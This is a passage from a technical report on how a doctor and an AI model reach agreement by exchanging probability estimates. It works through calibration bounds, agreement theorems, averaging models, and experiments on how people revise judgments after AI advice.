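Take a cell in which the model said v′ and the doctor replied v. Write D = v′ − v for the disagreement and e for the doctor's conditional bias, so that the average outcome in the cell is v − e. The doctor's number misses this average by e, and the model's misses it by D + e. The doctor's reply therefore lowers the squared error, per day in the cell, by

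(D + e)² − e² = D² + 2eD.

When e = 0, this equals D², as in the unbiased case. With a bias, it is still positive whenever |e| is less than half of |D|. In other words, the reply improves on the model's number if it is closer to the true rate.

Suppose the model estimates a 0.60 probability of a complication and the doctor estimates 0.40. If 49% of these patients have a complication, the doctor is off by nine points and the model by eleven, so using the doctor's estimate instead of the model's lowers the squared error by 0.004. If the rate is 52%, the doctor is off by twelve points and the model by eight, so using the doctor's estimate raises the squared error by 0.008.

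On every day that continues, the two numbers differ by at least ε, so a bias below ε/2 is always small enough. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is five percentage points, 150 times the theorem's limit. A careful professional might conceivably stay below it.

The number of rounds also remains bounded. Suppose the model is exactly calibrated and, on days when the exchange continues, the doctor's bias is never more than a quarter of the disagreement. Each of the doctor's rounds then reduces squared error by at least half the usual amount, and each of the model's rounds reduces it by the full amount. The limit for ε = δ = 0.1 rises from 1,000 rounds to about 1,333. If the bias is exactly half the disagreement, the doctor's rounds might not reduce the error at all, but the model's rounds would still keep the limit to about 2,000. On days when the exchange ends, even a small bias in the reply can raise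 the squared error, but by no more than e² and only once per day.

### Where the factor of 150 comes from

The theorem is so much stricter partly because it uses only the average miscalibration over all days, while the guaranteed fall in squared error comes only from the unresolved days, which may be as few as one in ten when δ = 0.1. An average of 0.00033 could come from 0.0033 on each of those days and zero on the others. Allowing for this worst case makes the theorem 10 times stricter.

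The remaining factor of 15 comes from the conversion into squared error. In the theorem, each unit of miscalibration counts as three units of squared error, however close the two numbers are. A rate of this kind is needed because a small distance to calibration doesn't rule out errors that correlate with the outcomes. A doctor's estimates might be slightly too high for patients who turn out to be fine and slightly too low for those who don't. In a cell where every reply is the same number, the errors can't vary in this way from patient to patient. Each unit of bias then adds at most 2D to the squared error, or 0.2 when the disagreement D is 0.1.

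The more generous limit therefore requires more detailed knowledge of the doctor, namely the bias in each cell. The round can lower the squared error despite a few bad cells, because only the total over all cells matters. A hospital that only wants to know whether the doctor's replies help doesn't need to know the biases. It can compare the average squared error of the doctor's replies with that of the model's preceding numbers, over the days that reached a given round.

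### Too little movement and too much

The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose the model says 0.60, the doctor's own estimate was 0.30, and the true rate for such patients is 0.50. A doctor who moves only to 0.35 misses by 0.15, against the model's 0.10, so the squared error is 0.0125 higher than the model's. A doctor who overreacts and moves to 0.57 misses by 0.07, and the squared error is 0.0051 lower than the model's. Overreacting does harm only if the doctor goes past 0.60, because any estimate between the true rate and the model's number is more accurate than the model's number.

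So stubbornness, unlike deference, threatens the guarantee. But the comparison here is with the model's last estimate, and a doctor can improve on that while doing worse than they would have alone. If the examination alone supports a correct estimate of 0.9 and the model's estimate is 0.5, a doctor who compromises on 0.7 is more accurate than the model but less accurate than if they had relied on the examination.

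Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the unaided human as the baseline instead. They express the effect of AI advice as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value.

In correlation neglect, a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though the person and the AI rely partly on the same facts. In a model of this error, when the overlap is moderate, double counting the shared facts can make a weak AI harmful, so it is better to withhold its advice until it becomes more capable.

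Double counting also fails the half-the-disagreement test. Suppose that half of all patients have a complication, and that the doctor and the model have both seen the same laboratory result, which puts the risk at 0.7. If the doctor mistakes the model's 0.7 for separate evidence, the combined odds are 49 to 9, so the doctor gives the model too much weight and overshoots its number, replying 0.84. The true rate is still 0.7, so the bias is as large as the disagreement, and the squared error rises by 0.021.

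### Four doctors and one model

A small example shows how much meeting the condition, reaching agreement and getting the right answer can differ. The risk of an operation is 0.5 + 0.2s + 0.2t, where the model receives a laboratory result s and the doctor observes an examination finding t. Each is +1 if adverse and −1 if favourable, and all four combinations are equally common. The risk is 0.9 when both findings are adverse, 0.1 when both are favourable, and 0.5 when they conflict. The tolerance ε is 0.05.

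The model first states 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the laboratory result. After that it is conversation calibrated with each doctor, because it has learned from earlier cases what that doctor's replies mean. The four doctors are a Bayesian, a copier who repeats the model's number, an unmoved doctor who always states the estimate from the examination, and a slow doctor who makes only 30% of each revision the model's number warrants.

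Shi and colleagues prove, for a task of the same form, that the excess squared error is the average squared gap between the stated number and the risk given all the facts. The model's first number is always 0.2 away from that risk, so every exchange starts with an excess of 0.04. The table shows the excess after each round, using the final number for exchanges that have already ended.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
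|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | ended | | | | |
| Copier | 0.04 | 0.04 | ended | | | | | |
| Unmoved doctor | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Slow doctor | 0.04 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0 | 0.0023 |

The Bayesian infers the laboratory result from the model's first number, combines it with the examination, and states the right risk. The model repeats it, and the exchange ends in round 3. This works because the effects of the two findings add together. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues recall a case in which the outcome depends only on whether the two sides' facts match. Neither side alone can predict better than 0.5, so even two Bayesians agree on 0.5 at once, although their combined facts would determine the outcome.

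Like Doctor C, the copier meets the theorem's condition perfectly and agrees in round 2 every day. The examination contributes nothing, so the excess squared error stays at 0.04.

The unmoved doctor puts the risk at 0.7 after an adverse examination and 0.3 after a favourable one. These estimates are calibrated in the ordinary sense. When both findings are adverse, the doctor and the model agree on 0.7 and stop there, although the risk is 0.9. When both are favourable, they stop at 0.3, although the risk is 0.1. These two cases make up half of all days, and in both the agreed estimate is off by 0.2.

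In the other half of cases, the findings conflict. If the model opens with 0.7, the unmoved doctor replies 0.3. The true risk is 0.5, so the doctor's bias is half the disagreement and the reply leaves the squared error unchanged. The model then moves to 0.5, the doctor repeats 0.3, and both keep giving these answers forever. From round 4 onwards, the bias equals the whole disagreement, and each of the doctor's replies raises the squared error by as much as the model has just lowered it.

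After an adverse laboratory result, the model's first number justifies raising the estimate based on the examination by 0.2. The slow doctor raises it by only 0.06, from 0.7 to 0.76 if the examination was adverse and from 0.3 to 0.36 if it was favourable. Either reply reveals the examination result, so the model answers with the true risk, 0.9 or 0.5. The slow doctor then moves 30% of the remaining distance each time. The gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.098, then 0.069, then 0.048, which is less than ε, so the exchange ends in round 8.

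The slow doctor's average bias in round 2 is 0.14, about 1,700 times the theorem's limit of ε²δ/3 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. From round 4 onwards, the doctor also fails the half-the-disagreement test every day. The model's number is already right by then, so each of the doctor's replies raises the squared error and the model then brings it back to zero. Every exchange still ends in agreement, within 0.05 of the true risk.

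Conversation calibration is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary. The theorem rules out long disagreement by showing that the squared error would have to keep falling. The slow doctor instead reaches agreement because the model's number stays the same and the doctor closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each round. Tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the theorem's bound by 25 but only increases the slow doctor's rounds from 8 to 18.

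This good result depends on the model and on the tolerance. A model that accepted the slow doctor's first reply and repeated it would end the exchange in round 3 with an excess of 0.0196. With ε = 0.07, half of the exchanges would end in round 2 because 0.76 is within 0.07 of 0.70, even though the risk for those patients is 0.9.

Distorted messages can also do more damage as the exchange goes on. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks to solve mazes, with each network seeing only half of the maze. When the networks exchanged undistorted probabilities, their success rate rose with each of four rounds. It fell from round to round when the researchers distorted the confidence of the messages, whether or not they also pulled each message toward the previous one.

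The slow doctor also understands what the model's number implies, but acts on too little of it. A doctor who just moves 30% of the way from their own estimate to the model's number does worse. If both findings are adverse, this doctor and the model both start at 0.7, so the doctor doesn't move, and they stop in round 2 on a number that is 0.2 too low. If the findings conflict, the doctor goes from 0.3 to 0.42 and agrees with the model in round 6. Every exchange ends sooner than with the slow doctor, but the final excess squared error is 0.021 instead of 0.0023.

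Splitting the difference becomes more harmful as the model becomes better informed than the doctor. Suppose the examination shifts the risk by only 0.1 while the laboratory result still shifts it by 0.2. The model's first number then has an excess squared error of 0.01, and the doctor's estimate without the model has an excess of 0.04. If the doctor moves a fraction w of the way to the model's number, the reply has an excess of 0.04(1 − w)² + 0.01w², which is below 0.01 only if w is more than 0.6. At w = 0.3 the excess is 0.0205, about twice the model's but about half of the doctor's without the model.

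## Other ways to weaken the Bayesian assumption

A doctor who always moves their estimate 30% of the way to the model's fails conversation calibration but still ends up agreeing with the model. So other assumptions can also replace perfect Bayesian reasoning. Some loosen one part of the Bayesian ideal and keep the rest, while others assume only that people average what they hear.

### Almost common knowledge and almost common priors

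Monderer and Samet weakened the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem needs to "common p-belief", which means that both people give probability at least p to the actual pair of posteriors, both give probability at least p to both doing so, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) gives Neeman's later version of the result. If two people share a prior and have common p-belief about their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95, the gap is at most five percentage points.

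Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove a similar theorem that also covers continuous evidence such as blood pressure. It concerns a group of patients and two fractions, which this report calls r and u because the paper's letters, δ and ε, already stand for other things here.

- Each side can pick out, from its own evidence alone, a set of patients that differs from the group by at most a fraction r of the group's size. Patients wrongly left out and patients wrongly included both count.
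- For all but a fraction u of the group, the model's posterior is q₁ and the doctor's is q₂.

If the two sides share a prior and 3r + 2u is at most 1, then

|q₁ − q₂| ≤ (2r + u)/(1 + r).

Suppose each side can pick out a group of 1,000 patients with at most 20 mistakes, and at most 10 patients in the group get some other pair of numbers. Then r = 0.02 and u = 0.01, and the two posteriors differ by at most 0.05/1.02, or about 0.049.

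The proof resembles Aumann's. Each side's number is the average outcome over a set of patients that this side can identify. The two sets may differ, but at least (1 − r − u)/(1 + r) of each, here 95.1%, also belongs to the other. The two averages can therefore differ by at most 0.049, even if all the remaining patients in one set have a complication and none in the other do.

The bound can be loose. In Aumann's example with four patient types, the model's estimate is 1/2 and the doctor's is 1/3 for types W, X and Y. The doctor can pick out exactly these three types, but the model's data can only pick out W and X, or all four. This makes r equal to 1/3, so the theorem allows a gap of 1/2, three times the actual gap of 1/6.

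Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider Bayesians who hear each other's posteriors through noise. If the noise has variance at most η, the average squared gap between their final posteriors is at most 2√(η × V), where V is the variance of the outcome. Suppose half of all patients have a complication, so that V is 0.25, and the noise is typically one percentage point. Then, however long the two talk, their final posteriors could still typically differ by as much as ten points.

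These theorems relax the part of Aumann's assumption that causes the least trouble in practice. When a doctor and a model exchange numbers on a screen, both have access to those numbers. The theorems still require the doctor to share the model's prior and to update exactly by Bayes' rule, conditions that are much less likely to hold.

Priors can also be almost common. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a measure of prior distance due to Hellman. For two people with one prior each, it adds up the differences between the probabilities they give to every possible situation. A small distance limits how often they can disagree by a lot, but not how large those disagreements can be. Suppose the doctor and the model have identical priors except about a type of patient who makes up 1% of cases. For these patients, the doctor puts the risk at 0.9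 and the model puts it at 0.1. The prior distance is only 0.016. But when both sides recognise that a patient is of this type, they stay at 0.9 and 0.1 because neither has anything left to learn from the other.

### Disagreement between would-be Bayesians

Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, keeps the common prior but drops the assumption of unlimited computation. Two people want to be Bayesians but can only estimate what a Bayesian would say, so their estimates contain errors. Suppose they agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily computed consistency conditions. Hanson proves that they can then agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This error is averaged over all possible situations, so it doesn't depend on which one they are in.

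Suppose the doctor stays at 0.4 and the model at 0.6 after each takes full account of the other's number. The doctor is then committed to believing, roughly, that the model's numbers are generally 0.2 too high compared with the doctor's own. Having examined this patient doesn't justify that belief. The examination explains why the two started from different numbers, but not why they still differ after each has allowed for what the other might know.

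This turns a dispute about one patient into a dispute about track records, which a hospital can investigate by comparing each side's average prediction with the complication rate. But it doesn't show how to end the exchange. Hanson's result doesn't specify a number of rounds, and two people with different priors can disagree for reasons unrelated to computation.

### Several participants and no common prior

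Nayebi drops the common prior as well. In this framework, N people and AI systems each have their own prior over D possible situations. They must all come within ε of one another on each of M quantities, such as the risk of an operation and the length of the hospital stay, with a probability of failure of at most δ. They still revise by Bayes' rule, and it must be common knowledge which situations each of them can tell apart. A doctor would have to know, for any patient, which other patients look the same in the model's data.

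The upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from a stage in which the participants exchange expectations until their remaining beliefs are consistent with a single prior. They all adopt that prior and then run Aaronson's protocol, which gives the second term. The second term grows with the seventh power of N because messages may have to travel through a chain of N participants, and the permitted failure has to be divided among about N² pairs. Going from two participants to three multiplies this term by about 17.

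For one doctor, one model and one quantity, the bound reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constants. With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term, D, depends on the number of possible situations, and 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million. With a common prior, the bound doesn't depend on the number of situations.

The first stage also has a gap, because it relies on a lemma that continued disagreement must soon give someone new information. This follows from Aumann's theorem if the doctor and the model share a prior, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose neither has any evidence about a patient, and their priors are 0.3 and 0.7. They can repeat these numbers forever without learning anything, and no single prior is consistent with both. The upper bound needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

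Nayebi proves that the hardest problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever protocol the participants use. Since log(1/ε) is about the number of bits needed to state one number to within ε, this requirement is small for a doctor and a model discussing a single risk. It becomes large when many participants must agree on many things, and the paper's main recommendation is to limit the number of values that AI systems must share with people.

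A stronger lower bound, MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)], where ν is the prior distance, applies to a narrower class of protocols in which the participants first construct a common prior and no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two situations by more than a fixed factor. Within this class, the required communication grows with the number of situations.

The exponential running time comes from limited computing power, because participants who cannot calculate what a message implies have to estimate it with a sampling tree like Aaronson's. With B samples at each level and one level per message, the number of steps grows like B raised to the number of messages. Even for two participants with a common prior and ε = δ = 1/2, the bound on sampling and evaluation steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This bound assumes that their conversation must be hard for an outside observer to distinguish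 from one between true Bayesians.

Differences over rare situations can also require many samples. If two priors differ by ν, some problems force the participants to draw about 1/ν samples from each other's priors before the first message. When the doctor and the model differ only about a type of patient seen once in a million cases, someone would have to ask the doctor about a million imaginary patients.

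Nayebi concedes that AI systems and "certainly humans" are not perfectly Bayesian, and offers the results as an ideal benchmark. The paper argues that if agreement is slow even for perfect reasoners, bounded rationality and noise can make it slower. But departing from Bayesian reasoning doesn't always slow agreement. A doctor who copies the model's first number agrees with it in round 2, however many situations there are and however far apart the priors are. Bayesians are the most accurate reasoners, but not the fastest to agree. The lower bounds therefore show only that anyone who agrees faster than they allow in those hard cases isn't revising as a Bayesian would, not that real people will take longer to agree.

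### People who average

The statistician Morris DeGroot studied people who draw no inferences from each other's numbers. At every step, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, usually including their own, and the weights never change. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the rule as

p(t) = T p(t − 1),

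where p(t) lists everyone's opinion at step t and each row of the table T contains one person's weights, which add up to 1.

Opinions converge to a single value under two mild conditions. Everyone must be able to influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and the pattern of influence must not cycle. It cycles, for example, when two people each adopt the other's number at the same moment and so swap numbers forever, which can't happen if they take turns. When both conditions hold, someone with the lowest opinion listens to someone with a higher one and moves up, while someone with the highest moves down, so the range shrinks.

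It is easy to construct a case in which convergence is certain but the limit is badly wrong. In the earlier example, the doctor finds a sign that 60% of patients with the complication and 20% of the others have, which raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.25. From the laboratory values, the model detects a second sign that 60% of patients with the complication and 10% of the others have, which on its own raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.40. If having one sign makes the other no more or less likely, both among patients with the complication and among the others, then out of 1,000 patients, 36 with the complication and 18 without it have both signs. The risk for a patient with both is therefore 36/54, or 0.67.

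Now each side moves halfway to the other's number whenever it speaks. The model opens with 0.40, the doctor answers 0.325, the model says 0.3625 and the doctor says 0.344. The last two numbers differ by less than ε = 0.02, so the two sides have agreed. If they continued, they would converge to 0.35.

Different weights wouldn't help, because no average of 0.25 and 0.40 can exceed 0.40, well short of 0.67. Each sign raises the risk above the base rate of 0.10, so a Bayesian adds the two pieces of evidence together, whereas averaging treats them as competing estimates of one quantity. The limit also gives the model twice as much influence as the doctor, although both always move halfway, because the model gives its estimate first and so the doctor adjusts first.

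Averaging does better when the opinions are separate estimates of the same quantity. Golub and Jackson assume that each person's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. As the population grows, the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. With 100 equally influential people who are each typically off by 0.10, the consensus is typically off by 0.01.

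With only two participants, one of them always has at least half the influence, so the errors cannot average out in this way. If both are typically off by 0.10, the best possible consensus is still off by about 0.07. Golub and Jackson also cite a theorem by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel that averaging in a group of fixed size makes the best use of everyone's information only if the weights satisfy an exact condition. For example, if the doctor's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the model must have exactly four times the doctor's influence. Golub and Jackson find that how fast a group converges is unrelated to how accurate its consensus is, so quick agreement isn't a sign of good weights.

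### Recommendations from a black box

The averaging rule takes the weights as given. In *Learning from a Black Box*, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) derive a similar rule from what someone can reasonably do with advice whose origin they don't understand. To apply Bayes' rule to the advice "don't operate", a doctor must know how often the model would give it for patients who would have a complication and how often for patients who wouldn't. Ke, Wu and Zhao argue that users of a complex algorithm know very little about these frequencies, and that even its programmers may not know them. Bayes' rule may also fail for advice that the user had thought impossible, which can be the most informative kind. Their example is a move AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which many observers took for a mistake but professional players later admired.

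They therefore set out conditions that a sensible reaction to advice might satisfy and work out which rules satisfy them. Two of these conditions lead to what they call the contraction rule. The first is that if one person is less confident than another that one option beats a second, the same advice should not reverse this order. The other is that people eventually come round to advice that enough independent sources repeat. Under the contraction rule,

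new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × recommended belief.

The recommended belief is one that would justify the advice, and w is the person's trust in it. Both can depend on the advice, but not on the person's prior belief.

Suppose operating is right if the risk is below 0.5. The doctor takes "operate" to mean a risk of 0.2 and "don't operate" to mean 0.8, and w is 0.5. If equally good sources alternate between the two recommendations, the doctor's estimate eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, so the doctor favours whatever the last source recommended. A Bayesian who thought the sources equally reliable would let each opposing pair cancel out.

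Ke and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy the strong version of the first condition and also treat endlessly alternating advice as a tie. Some rules that weaken the first condition do treat such advice as a tie, but they make people conservative. For example, a doctor who starts out against operating and hears "operate" from one source after another ends up indifferent and never favours the operation.

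The contraction rule also treats repeated advice from a single model as if it came from a new source, because it uses only the current belief and the latest advice. Suppose a doctor with w = 0.3 starts at 0.7 and hears advice that suggests a risk of 0.2. After hearing it four times, the doctor is at 0.32, although the last three times added no new information. If the model never changed its advice, the doctor's belief would keep moving toward the model's, whether or not the model was right.

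### Which assumptions are weaker, and which can be checked

| Assumption about the human | What it guarantees | What records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a common prior and almost common knowledge | Nearly equal posteriors | Miscalibration would show that the prior is wrong or the revision inexact |
| Would-be Bayesian with a common prior (Hanson) | Lasting disagreement implies disagreement about average error | Each side's average error |
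| Bayesian without a common prior (Nayebi) | Agreement, if the exchange first produces a common prior | Little, since almost any sequence of replies fits some prior |
| Averaging with fixed weights (DeGroot) | Convergence, but not accuracy | Whether the weights stay fixed |
| Contraction rule (Ke and colleagues) | Compliance with repeated advice | Whether trust depends on the earlier belief |
| Conversation calibration | Agreement and lower squared error | Conditional bias in each cell |

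Almost common knowledge is weaker than Aumann's full assumption, but it requires more of the doctor than conversation calibration does. If the shared prior is correct, a Bayesian is automatically calibrated. Nayebi's assumption and calibration don't imply each other. A Bayesian with a badly wrong prior satisfies Nayebi's assumption but fails calibration, while a doctor who copies the model is calibrated but fails Nayebi's assumption. Averaging doesn't imply calibration either. When the averaging doctor responded to the model's 0.40 with 0.325, the true rate among such patients was 0.67. The contraction rule is somewhat more flexible than fixed-weight averaging because trust can vary with the advice.

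Averaging is the easiest of these assumptions to test, because the test doesn't need outcomes. A hospital can check whether the doctor's round-4 prediction always lies the same fraction of the way from their round-2 prediction to the model's round-3 one. To check the first reply, it would also have to ask the doctor for an estimate before the model's first prediction, which isn't part of the standard exchange. A few dozen exchanges might be enough to show that a doctor averages, but they wouldn't show whether the agreed predictions are good. Testing calibration requires outcomes from thousands of cases, and a doctor who passes has improved on the model's predictions, or at least not made them worse.

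## How people revise a judgment after one recommendation

Most experiments on advice stop after a single recommendation. The participant states a first estimate, sees the advice and states a revised estimate, which corresponds to the doctor's reply in round 2 of the exchange. Researchers need the first estimate to measure how much each participant revised it, but conversation calibration depends only on how the reply compares with outcomes.

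### Two measures of revision

Psychologists usually report the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance available:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor first puts a risk at 0.40, the model's estimate is 0.20, and the doctor revises to 0.34. The doctor has moved 0.06 of the 0.20 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor had adopted it.

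A weight as low as 0.3 can satisfy conversation calibration. If 34% of the patients with this pair of numbers have a complication, the conditional bias is zero and the doctor was right to move so little. If only 25% do, the bias is +0.09 and the doctor stayed too close to the first estimate. The right weight can also exceed 1. In the earlier example of two separate warning signs, the doctor started at 0.25 and the model's estimate was 0.40, but the correct estimate given both signs was 0.67, which requires a weight of 2.8.

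Economists more often use a regression based on Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a complication by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the complication than among the others. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so researchers can fit

log-odds of revised estimate = d × log-odds of first estimate + b × log of likelihood ratio.

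A Bayesian has b = d = 1. A person with b below 1 reacts too weakly to the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. A person with d below 1 gives the starting probability too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. The earlier patient had a starting risk of 0.10 and a sign that is three times as common among patients with the complication as among those without it, so the correct answer is 0.25. A doctor with b = 0.5 and d = 1 says 0.16, a bias of −0.09, and a doctor with b = 1 and d = 0.5 says 0.50, a bias of +0.25.

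The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same reply. Suppose a doctor with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 sees the patient with two warning signs. The model's sign is six times as common among patients with the complication, so this doctor moves from 0.25 to about 0.38. The doctor used about a quarter of the model's evidence according to the regression, but almost deferred to the model according to the weight of advice, which is 0.85. Neither measure shows the conditional bias of −0.29, which is what matters for the exchange.

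### A test that needs only accuracy

Few experiments report average outcomes for each combination of advice and reply, but many can still show that replies are not calibrated in every combination. If they were, their average squared error in each combination would be no higher than that of the model's number, and someone who acted on whether the reply was above 0.5 would be right at least as often as someone who followed the advice. An experiment in which the replies do worse than the advice on either measure therefore shows that the condition fails.

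People who see the advice and still do worse than the advice alone have broken the condition. Doing at least as well as the advice proves little, because anyone who copies it will match it, even someone who would have done better without it.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 effect sizes from 106 studies. Humans and AIs working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. When the AI was better alone and the study measured accuracy or squared error, a worse combined result means the human's replies were not conversation calibrated. When the human was better alone, the result doesn't show whether the replies were conversation calibrated.

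### Holding on to the first estimate

Much of the older evidence comes from judge–advisor experiments, a design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" estimates a quantity such as a distance, an age or a count, then hears an adviser's figure and gives a final answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites reviews concluding that judges give advice too little weight relative to their first opinion.

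Whether giving advice little weight produces a conditional bias depends on how good the adviser is. If judge and adviser make independent errors of the same typical size, the best answer lies halfway between their estimates. A judge who moves only 30% of the way always stops short of that point, by a fifth of the original gap. But if the adviser's errors are typically about one and a half times as large as the judge's, 30% is the right weight and there is no bias. A judge–advisor study therefore has to record the true values and sort them by advice and final answer, because the average weight of advice isn't enough to detect the bias.

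Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from 377 US residents. Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave one of two recommendations, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. About half of the participants learned nothing about the data-generating process (the "DGP" in the paper's title), which turns a face into a recommendation. The others learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, along with its success rates for people over and under 21.

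In 78.6% of cases the participant didn't change the estimate, and 8.5% of participants never changed one. Those who were already confident and heard the AI agree changed their estimates by less than 0.01 on average. The largest changes came from people who were almost certain and heard the AI disagree, while people near 0.5 changed their estimates much less.

Kovach and colleagues compared three rules that might produce this pattern. The first is the log-odds regression with an added general lean toward "over 21". The second is the contraction rule of Ke and colleagues, under which a person moves a fixed fraction of the way toward a belief that would justify the advice. The third is weighted inertial updating, under which a person changes their belief only if they disagree with the advice, and then moves part of the way to 0.5, the nearest belief that doesn't contradict it.

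The table below applies the fitted rules to four cases. The two middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range of first estimates. The Bayes' rule column treats the AI's advice as independent of what the participant saw in the photograph.

| First estimate | AI's advice | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule | Log-odds rule | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
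| 0.025 | over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.45 | over 21 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | under 21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.976 | under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The log-odds rule fits worst overall, with an average squared prediction error of 0.0402 on data held back from the fitting, against 0.0336 for both the contraction rule and inertial updating. It predicts that people who are nearly certain will barely change their judgment, but they changed it most. Yet when the rules are compared for each participant separately, the log-odds rule predicted best for 37.7%, the contraction rule for 34.5% and inertial updating for 27.9%, so a designer who models every user with one of these rules will use the wrong rule for most of them.

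Compared with Bayes' rule, participants overreacted to the advice when they had been nearly certain and underreacted otherwise. But this comparison takes their first estimates at face value, and those estimates were poor. The median participant's squared error before the advice was 0.267. Since half of the faces belonged to people over 21, always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, the worst score a calibrated forecaster can get. A participant whose first estimate of 0.025 was badly overconfident may have been right to move to 0.32, or should have moved further.

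On average, participants' final estimates were less accurate than the AI's advice. After the advice, participants were on the correct side of 0.5 in 66.2% of cases, up from 61.8%, but the AI alone was right in 76.3%. The AI was also more accurate than 91% of the participants' final estimates. People who did worse than the advice they had just read can't have been conversation calibrated.

The figures also give a minimum size for the error. Participants initially leaned the other way from the AI in 37.5% of cases, and nearly all revisions went toward the AI, so they still leaned the other way in at most about that share. For the AI to be ten points more accurate, it must have been right in at least 63% of those remaining disagreements. Participants gave its answer less than a 50% chance in all of them, so on average they set that probability at least 13 points too low. This is well beyond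 the five points that the half-the-disagreement test allows when ε is 0.1. The data contain the advice, the reply and the true age for every case, so a full table of conditional bias would require no new experiment.

Participants who were told about the AI's accuracy revised their estimates in much the same way as those who were not, and in a survey afterwards the two groups put its accuracy at 68% and 67% on average. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate did give it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first estimates gave it less.

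### The same accuracy under a different label

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found a similar reluctance among professionals. They recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from 21.5% of the country's clinics, and gave them descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians stated a diagnosis and a treatment before and after seeing one more piece of evidence, which was an AI prediction for some and, for others, the result of a dipstick, the test strip clinics commonly use. The two were equally accurate, but physicians revised their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI.

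This comparison shows that at least one group is biased, but not which one. Suppose both groups start at 0.50, the dipstick group moves to 0.70, and the AI group, moving 41% less, stops at about 0.62. The two pieces of evidence are equally informative, so the correct answer is the same for both groups, and at least one group must be off by 0.04 or more. The AI group may be too cautious, or the dipstick group may trust a familiar test too much.

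About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. They worked in clinics that used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing resembled those of the other physicians. Like Doctor A's, their replies would be too low after positive predictions and too high after negative ones, unless the AI's predictions added nothing to what they already knew.

The physicians who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not, which means overreacting to the weaker kind of result and underreacting to the stronger. Huang and colleagues also report that these errors led to more antibiotic prescriptions. That is consistent with estimates that were too high, but a prescription also depends on the physician's threshold for prescribing.

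The trial registration, *AI adoption in primary care* (2025), describes the patients as hypothetical, so the study has no true outcomes. Measuring the conditional bias directly would have required records of past patients with known final diagnoses, with the physicians' probabilities grouped by the evidence the physicians saw.

People don't always discount advice because it comes from an AI. Kovach and colleagues re-examined four tasks from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which laypeople received identical numerical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants revised their judgments similarly under both labels. The Danish comparison was with an instrument that physicians use routinely, and this may explain more of the 41% than the word "AI" does.

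### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists who see an AI's reading of an X-ray have already looked at the X-ray themselves, so they may double count the evidence they share with the AI, an error called correlation neglect.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read past cases with the X-ray alone or with the X-ray plus the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same patient with and without the AI, either in sessions at least two weeks apart or one reading after the other. Five experienced chest specialists read every case, and a patient counted as having an abnormality if the specialists' average probability for it was above 0.5.

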